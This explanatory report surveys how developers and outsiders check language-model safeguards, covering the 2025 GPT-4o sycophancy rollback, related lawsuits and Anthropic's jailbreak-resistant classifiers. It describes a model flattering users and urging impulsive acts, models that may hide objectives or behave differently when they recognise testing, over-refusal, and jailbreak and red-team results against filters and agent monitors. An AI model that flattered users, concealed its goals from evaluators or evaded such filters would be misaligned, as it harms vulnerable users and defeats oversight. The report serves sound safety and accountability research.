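# Developer-Side and External Measures for Making Deployed Language Models Trustworthy

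## What developers do after pretraining and what outsiders can check

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and offer them to the public as chatbots and to other businesses to build into their own products. After pretraining, the first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. The companies therefore add developer-side measures, which are meant to make the model safer or more reliable. They train the model further, block certain requests with separate programs, give the model standing instructions, and monitor how customers use the service. External measures are the checks and constraints that people outside the company apply, from a user who notices something odd to a court that orders documents. Most of these people cannot inspect the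 model, its training or the company's records, so they have to take the developer's word on many points.

### How a chatbot comes together

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the collection combined public internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes at release about a model's testing and safeguards. Pretraining produces the model's parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that encode a great deal of knowledge. The model does not yet have a consistent way of responding to a person who asks a question.

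Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt and the company rates the responses with a set of reward signals. The company then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it.

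The weight given to each training signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In a made-up example, a blunt answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up three quarters of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.525. If approval makes up three quarters, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.775 to 0.575, and training pushes the model towards flattery. People outside the company cannot see these weights in the finished chatbot.

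Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. A model that learns to refuse too readily also turns away harmless questions. Developers measure both this error and the opposite one, answering requests the model should decline.

The remaining layers are outside the model. A filter is a separate program, often a trained model called a classifier, that blocks or flags requests or answers. A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message, and the operator can rewrite it much faster than a developer can retrain the model. When tests showed that Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and left the training fix for later models. A business that uses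 the same model through the programming interface writes its own system prompt, so it does not get the prompt change automatically.

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 for working code to break into a hospital's network. The request arrives with the system prompt in front of it. If a classifier detects the cybersecurity topic in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user which model answered. The API instead blocks the request by default and returns a category of reason. If the classifier misses the request, perhaps because the user disguised it as a homework exercise, the main remaining safeguard is Fable 5's refusal training. Some services also filter the answer.

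Developers then consider the account's history. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes metrics on users who break its policies, automatic actions past certain thresholds, and human review of difficult cases. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT‑6 Astra to be able to refuse more broadly when a user is flagged as high-risk, so the same prompt can get different answers on different accounts.

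### Who checks, and with what access

Outsiders differ in what they can see, and even more in what they can force a company to do.

| Who | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Answers to their own requests, and any notice the product shows | Nothing; they can complain in public or leave |
| Independent researchers | Usually the same, plus published documents | Nothing |
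| Hired auditors and evaluators | Whatever the contract grants: early models, documents, sometimes staff | Only what the contract promises |
| Government institutes | Models before release and some internal material, by agreement | Usually nothing, since developers take part voluntarily |
| Regulators | Filings that the law requires, and records they demand in an inquiry | Documents, fines and, under some laws, changes to a product |
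| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce | Disclosure, damages and orders, once somebody sues |

The institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They lack legal force, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. A court can investigate more deeply than any of the others, but usually does so after the harm has occurred.

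Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* points out that assessors with no relationship to a company are the most free to criticise it, since they need not fear its displeasure, but they tend to have the least information and often lack the technical details to verify much. Bogen also complains that terms are used loosely. Strictly, an audit is an independent party's assessment of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, while an evaluator tests a model's behaviour or abilities and may have no standard to judge them by. Bogen gives the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires an independent party to measure one particular kind of bias. The results can be compared across companies, but this approach is poorly suited to finding forms of discrimination that nobody had thought of.

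*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the usual terms for access from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests to a model and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, so the tester can also fine-tune the model and see the results. Grey-box access lies between the two; a tester might see, for instance, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests, none of which come with the weights.

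Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so any researcher with enough computing power has white-box access. Anyone can also run the model without the provider's filters and account monitoring, which leaves only the measures trained into its weights.

### Three questions about a safeguard

People can trust a product for bad reasons, but it is trustworthy to the extent that the evidence warrants relying on it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) similarly ties a developer's trustworthiness to whether it routinely gives sufficient evidence for its claims. The paper compares this to flying, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety and would be foolish to rely on a manufacturer's publicity. It adds that a developer's values also matter, as does the recourse it offers to people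 it harms.

Evidence about a single safeguard needs to show whether it exists, whether it works, and whether it is still in place today. Black-box access helps answer some of these questions more than others.

An outsider who sees a refusal knows that something in the system caused it, but not whether it was training, a filter or a line in the system prompt. Casper and colleagues list this among the basic limits of black-box testing, because the tester cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. Fable 5 is an example. Anthropic sells the same weights, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a few vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. In tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters send that work to Opus 4.8. An outsider who tried to measure Fable 5's hacking ability through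 the public product would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

A measure can also be invisible to users. In the first version of the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable kind. Willison (2026) quoted the passage under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". The product gave no notice, so a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether a safeguard or an ordinary failure was the cause. People knew about the limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the protest that followed and how Anthropic quickly replaced the hidden limit with an open switch to Opus 4.8.

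Black-box testing can show that safeguards fail more easily than it can show that they work, because a single harmful answer proves that they can fail. If a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from some population and the system refuses every one, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such requests would get through. That bound does not apply to attackers, who search for the few requests that would get through instead of drawing at random.

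Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests provide good evidence that a capability is present and are adequate for setting bounds on bias. But these tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same record as a model without one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, gives this concern some practical basis because it can change the model's behaviour. Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine internal activity as well, but concede that the methods for doing so are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

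*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system would behave in practice. It also carries fewer risks than giving auditors the weights. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues argue, and the disagreement is over which claims need deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an academic consensus that deeper access permits greater scrutiny, and finds a gap between the secure access arrangements that are possible and those that companies have set up.

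The third question is whether the measure is still in place. A tester who can only send requests to the model is better placed to check this than an expert who inspected the weights months ago, because the tester can repeat the same requests every day. But answers vary from one run to the next, and a provider can change the system behind an endpoint (the online address where it answers requests with a named model) without changing the endpoint's name. A shift in the answers shows at most that something is different. The hidden limit in Fable 5 lasted about two days before Anthropic rewrote both the safeguard and the system card, so even an accurate report on the first version would have been out of date almost immediately.

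Finding out what changed in a deployed model requires records. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-resistant log that shows which version and settings were live at a given time and who approved them. They write that companies now often scatter this information across trackers, configuration files and emails. There is an accountability gap when nobody outside the company can check a developer's claim or enforce its duty.

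### Where inside and outside blur

Several companies often build a chatbot together, although the discussion so far has assumed a single developer observed by outsiders. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employer's mental-health chatbot to which a worker writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines, a service from another supplier classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. The employer ends up with a formal report about a worker who was only briefly in a bad mood. Each supplier can generally see and control only its own part, so testing any one part could miss the problem.

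Some safeguards are carried out by businesses that sit between a model's developer and its users. These businesses are outsiders to the developer, though their own users would see them as insiders. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* asks them to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, and lets them choose whether to share coded user identities that would let Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely.

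Customers who fine-tune a model go further, because they change its weights. Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank that trains another company's model on its customer-service transcripts and later has to explain why the assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a company as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends a model's capabilities. The bank probably does neither, and the definition expressly excludes a company that only hosts the fine-tuning service. But fine-tuning can bring out dormant harmful abilities, which is why Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to fine-tune models themselves.

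*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first such exercise, in March 2026, one person from the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. These evaluators can answer questions that black-box testers cannot about whether a measure exists and is currently in use, but they work on the developer's terms. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose letting the developer redact sensitive details before publication while the evaluator keeps editorial control.

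### The idea of outside scrutiny, 2020 to 2026

Much of the vocabulary comes from the 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. AI companies had published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. The report called for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that can be checked against evidence. Its ten recommendations included rewards for people who find flaws, the sharing of incidents, and funding for academics to buy computing power. On third-party auditing, it recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed auditing the company's governance, the model before release, and each application, with the findings from each layer informing the next. It left open who should do the auditing. *Towards Publicly Accountable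 Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) listed what outside scrutineers need, namely access, a searching attitude, effort in proportion to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. It warned that whoever controls access can block the scrutiny, and cited Enron, whose auditors were too close to its management and missed the fraud.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that auditing as it defined the term, with deep and secure access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as any user. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders the means to repeat the assessment. Assessments mostly covered models and seldom examined safeguards or how companies make decisions. Participation was voluntary and limited to a few developers, and evaluators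 depended on these developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues proposed graded levels of assurance and a profession of mostly private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the pace of AI development. They acknowledged the danger of relying on clients for income, since financial auditors have failed badly when a few large clients paid most of their fees.

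## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, caught by users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began rolling the update back three days after finishing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI had run four kinds of checks on the update before launch, but none of them prevented its release. Users, who had only black-box access, noticed the problem over a weekend.

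### From rollout to rollback

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the April update began as many candidate versions and that staff called the winner HH.

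The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Otherwise the company said little, because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

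Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. It did not publish its system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules) had extracted the text from before and after the change. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, posted a comparison. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to match "the user's vibe", and in the new one it told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and a much fuller one on Friday 2 May.

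OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG and the company described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions Altman meant when he wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people.

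### How the thumbs-up data changed the training

On 2 May OpenAI traced the problem to post-training. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Adding a signal can change which answers training favours even if the existing signals stay the same. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not disclose what that signal measures or how much weight any signal carried.

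For example, a user might ask whether to quit their job to sell an app that nobody has tried. One possible answer is candid about the risk, while another calls the plan brave.

| Signal (invented numbers) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Thumbs-up data | 0.4 | 0.9 | none | 0.40 |
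| **Total before** | 0.81 | 0.56 | | |
| **Total after** | 0.65 | 0.70 | | |

Before the change, training makes the candid answer more likely. The thumbs-up data then gets 40 per cent of the weight, the older weights shrink in proportion, and the flattering answer scores higher overall. The primary signal still scores the candid answer 0.4 higher, but that lead now adds only about 0.17 to the total, down from 0.28. With these scores, the order reverses once the thumbs-up data has more than a third of the weight.

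OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The same numbers illustrate how this could happen. If the thumbs-up data has a weight of 30 per cent, the candid answer stays ahead by 0.025. A second change, to memory, might let the model tailor its praise to the user and raise the flattering answer's thumbs-up score from 0.9 to 1.0. This would not affect the totals without the thumbs-up data, but with that data included it would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.005. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

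The newsletter Interconnects AI argued at the time that sycophancy probably results when the person who asks a question also grades the answer, as happens with thumbs-up data, whereas a hired rater has no stake in hearing that somebody else's business plan is good. OpenAI had been collecting this data for a couple of years, and Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on it in this way before.

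### Four checks before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results for HH generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

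Expert testing came closest to catching the problem. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them felt that HH was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and, according to three employees, had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, the people who approved the launch could have known that the problem was sycophancy.

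HH came from a shortlist of the candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety. The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, and also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. The tests that could block a launch mostly did not cover people who mean no harm but want to hear that a bad plan is brilliant. OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

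In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version, HH, to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. This evidence was weaker than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the A/B test also counted. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in both training and the test.

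OpenAI had good quantitative results, but its testers had misgivings. It launched the update because trial users had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Business considerations may also have influenced the decision, since by April the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

### What users could and could not find out

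Users exposed a failure that OpenAI's measurements had missed, and they did so faster than any outside institution. Trial users had liked HH, but the public hated it. The A/B test averaged quick reactions over many ordinary exchanges, while the public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who shared the most absurd answers. Neither group could tell how common the bad answers were. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. With that many users, a few hundred screenshots are consistent with almost any rate of bad answers.

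Users also could not tell what had changed. The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter, described people debating whether the flattery came from post-training or from the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, encouraged the system-prompt theory by writing that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The leaked prompt was genuine and seemed to confirm this theory, but OpenAI later told Willison that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers said the phrase had been there for much longer.

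The complaints also depended on the change being sudden. GG had been in use since late March without a comparable outcry, although Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Users who enjoy the flattery have little reason to report it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In spring 2025, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

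Several central facts became public only because OpenAI chose to publish them:

- The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately.
- One change turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a reward signal, and the combination weakened the primary signal.
- No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy.
- The offline evaluations and A/B tests were favourable, while some expert testers had doubts.
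- OpenAI weighed those doubts against the numbers and launched anyway.

Seven months later, the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries supported much of this account, including the finding that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Some spoke with the company's approval. The explanation of the reward signals still depends on statements from OpenAI and its staff, because outsiders have not had access to the training records.

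### The Model Spec as a yardstick

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave. The document explicitly discourages sycophancy, so critics could say that the April update broke OpenAI's own rule, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about taste. Users can compare a model's answers with a specification of this kind to distinguish a model that has failed to follow its developer's intentions from one that follows intentions they dislike.

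*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Outsiders can look at how the model behaves or at what the developer does to make it comply, but both kinds of evidence have gaps. Some violations are hard to notice because a manipulated user may not realise what has happened. Developers' tests can miss how people really use the product, especially in very long conversations, and some rules have no obvious test. Chan cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, which covers destructive actions on data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. When a violation does become public, outsiders often cannot tell whether it was an isolated fault or part of a pattern. This was a problem with HH, since OpenAI wrote about one bad update,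 and only Altman's remark and the later reporting showed that the previous version had the same fault.

Chan wants developers to report a test result for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there is none, and to keep reporting after release. He also wants them to list their incidents in one place and say who is responsible for compliance. He doubts that these measures would be enough. A developer could misreport its results, and even an accurate figure may mean little, because nobody knows how much better 98 per cent adherence is than 95 per cent. A company that must publish its scores may also write vaguer rules, or leave out the ones it expects to break. Existing disclosure duties in the United States and the European Union probably cover only some of the behaviours in a specification.

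### What OpenAI changed, and what others have measured since

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and offer a choice of default personalities. On 2 May it added that behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

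Some of this is easy to confirm. By late 2025 users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky". The system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, has a section on sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, notes in its references that this section documents the rollback and a new reward signal aimed at sycophancy. The new signal is the repair one would expect if OpenAI's diagnosis was right, though the evidence for it is again OpenAI's own document.

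The promise to block launches is much harder to check. OpenAI need not announce a launch that it cancels, so an outsider cannot tell whether it applies the rule strictly or not at all. The pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

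Outside tests suggest that GPT-5 was an improvement. Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of users' wellbeing, found that it did significantly better in simulated crises. The model still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

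Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made the broadest measurement of sycophancy across the market in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, with the user leaning a different way in each message. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the paper's main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

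In the main experiment, with 1,500 participants, talking to the sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive these choices further apart. The choices probably converged because the chatbot also supplied useful information and users allowed for its bias. When the experimenters made the chatbot more sycophantic, the effect shrank, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

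That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users preferred HH. The difference in settings may explain this, since people deciding how to invest can tell that flattery is not helping them, while someone sharing a poem or a grievance may enjoy it. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy distorts most decisions. It is much weaker evidence about the effects on someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day over several months, because an average over short tasks could hide severe harm to a few people.

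Independent testers also have to choose which product to test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the chat app with the default programming interface for four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, using the same 1,000 prompts. It measured, among other things, how often a model validated the user, and the results differed between the app and the interface. Researchers usually prefer the programming interface because it is easier to automate, but OpenAI's April update was to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so testing only the interface could have misrepresented what users were seeing.

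### What the lawsuits have added

The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT conversations concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking with the chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI rolled out HH, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The family is suing over GPT-4o's design in general, including its memory, its humanlike manner and its sycophancy.

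The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, takes much of its evidence from Adam's chat history and from material that OpenAI had published. The lawyers allege that by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, that two thirds of his conversations touched on mental health, and that OpenAI's systems tracked this without ever ending a conversation. They also allege that the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk on OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful content. No court has yet ruled on these allegations at trial.

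The lawyers also compared successive versions of OpenAI's behaviour rules. Until May 2024, they write, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then told it to give users space "to feel heard and understood", and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care. If this is accurate, a model could have followed the rules more closely each year and still become less safe for someone like Adam. Publishing the rules lets outsiders see when the developer changes them, but does not prevent the changes.

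The complaint cites OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in tests that asked a single harmful question, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI retested it for the GPT-5 system card using conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. The perfect score may have been accurate, but the single-question test did not resemble the way Adam used the product.

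Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also sued OpenAI in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities. If so, OpenAI's monitoring worked but the company failed to report what it found, and a tester could not have discovered that failure by prompting the model.

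The litigation has grown quickly but moved slowly. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined twelve California cases on 3 February and paused them until a trial judge took over. The pause also barred new motions to force disclosure. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate federal case went ahead after a judge refused to halt it in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

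Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, after a similar one from Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI's explanation of the April update only partly supports their case, because the company confirmed that it trained on user approval and overrode its testers but described the flattery as a mistake.

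By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but OpenAI argues that this rule does not apply because it provides a service. If the court agrees, the families will have to prove negligence, and to do that they will need OpenAI's internal records of what it tested, what its staff warned about and who decided to launch.

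## Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and their outside tests

In February 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a method for building filters meant to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It gave the public a week to defeat the filters and offered money for doing so, and one person succeeded. OpenAI, by contrast, had no launch test for the flattery that embarrassed it two months later. Anthropic has since rebuilt the filters and put them in front of much more capable models. Outsiders have kept testing them, mostly under conditions set by Anthropic.

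The main worry is a universal jailbreak, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and yields detailed, specific and harmful information. Sharma and colleagues worry less about a single harmful answer, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice cannot tell which answers are right. If each step needs one detailed answer and an attacker gets it 60 per cent of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6 per cent (0.6^10). Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A persistent attacker could also retry the steps that failed.

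### Written rules and two filters

The "constitution" lists, in plain English, the kinds of content that the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that they needed the list of allowed content to keep the filters from blocking too many harmless questions.

Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates, rewords and disguises these examples so that the filters learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors and fine-tunes two language models on all of it.

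One of these models reads the request before Claude answers. The other reads the answer as Claude produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The training procedure compares each estimate with the answer's label, harmful or harmless, and adds up the errors, which favours a filter that spots a harmful answer early. Later in training, the procedure gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far, because in use a single high estimate is enough to end the answer.

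Unlike refusal training, which changes Claude's weights, a filter offers no protection once people can download the model. But Anthropic can rewrite a filter's rules and retrain it without changing Claude, and it can give different customers different filters. Someone who persuades Claude to answer a dangerous request still has to get the answer past the filter.

Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training with filters on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to get past the filters. A model with neither safeguard gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the prompts, and refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14 per cent. Adding the request filter reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is low, probably because the participants had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get them through.

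### The 2025 bounty and public challenge

The first large test was a private bounty on a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions.

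That prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on claude.ai. One participant also seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, until Anthropic discovered that its software was still sending up to 128 tokens after the answer filter had flagged them. The team did not count this against the filters, which had worked, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

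Anthropic then built a version that required less computation and covered only chemical weapons. In a test of about 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude's refusal training alone and 4.4 per cent succeeded with the filters added. The filters increased computation by 23.7 per cent and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, but it applies only to the chemical-weapons filter. When the team applied the improved method to the broader rules of the prototype that had survived the bounty, the rate of false refusals was about 1.74 per cent.

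The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people together spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

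### A cheaper successor

Further testing found attacks that worked because each filter checked only one side of the conversation. An answer that looks innocent alone can be alarming next to the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This increased the computation needed to run the system by half, so they added a first stage that uses less computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to the combined filter.

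In the final design, the first stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations. Claude already calculates these to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic on to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the filter's score, weighted 0.45. Suppose that scores above zero lead to a block, and an exchange scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the filter. The total is 1.1 − 1.35, or −0.25, so the answer goes through, whereas the probe alone would have blocked it.

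Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

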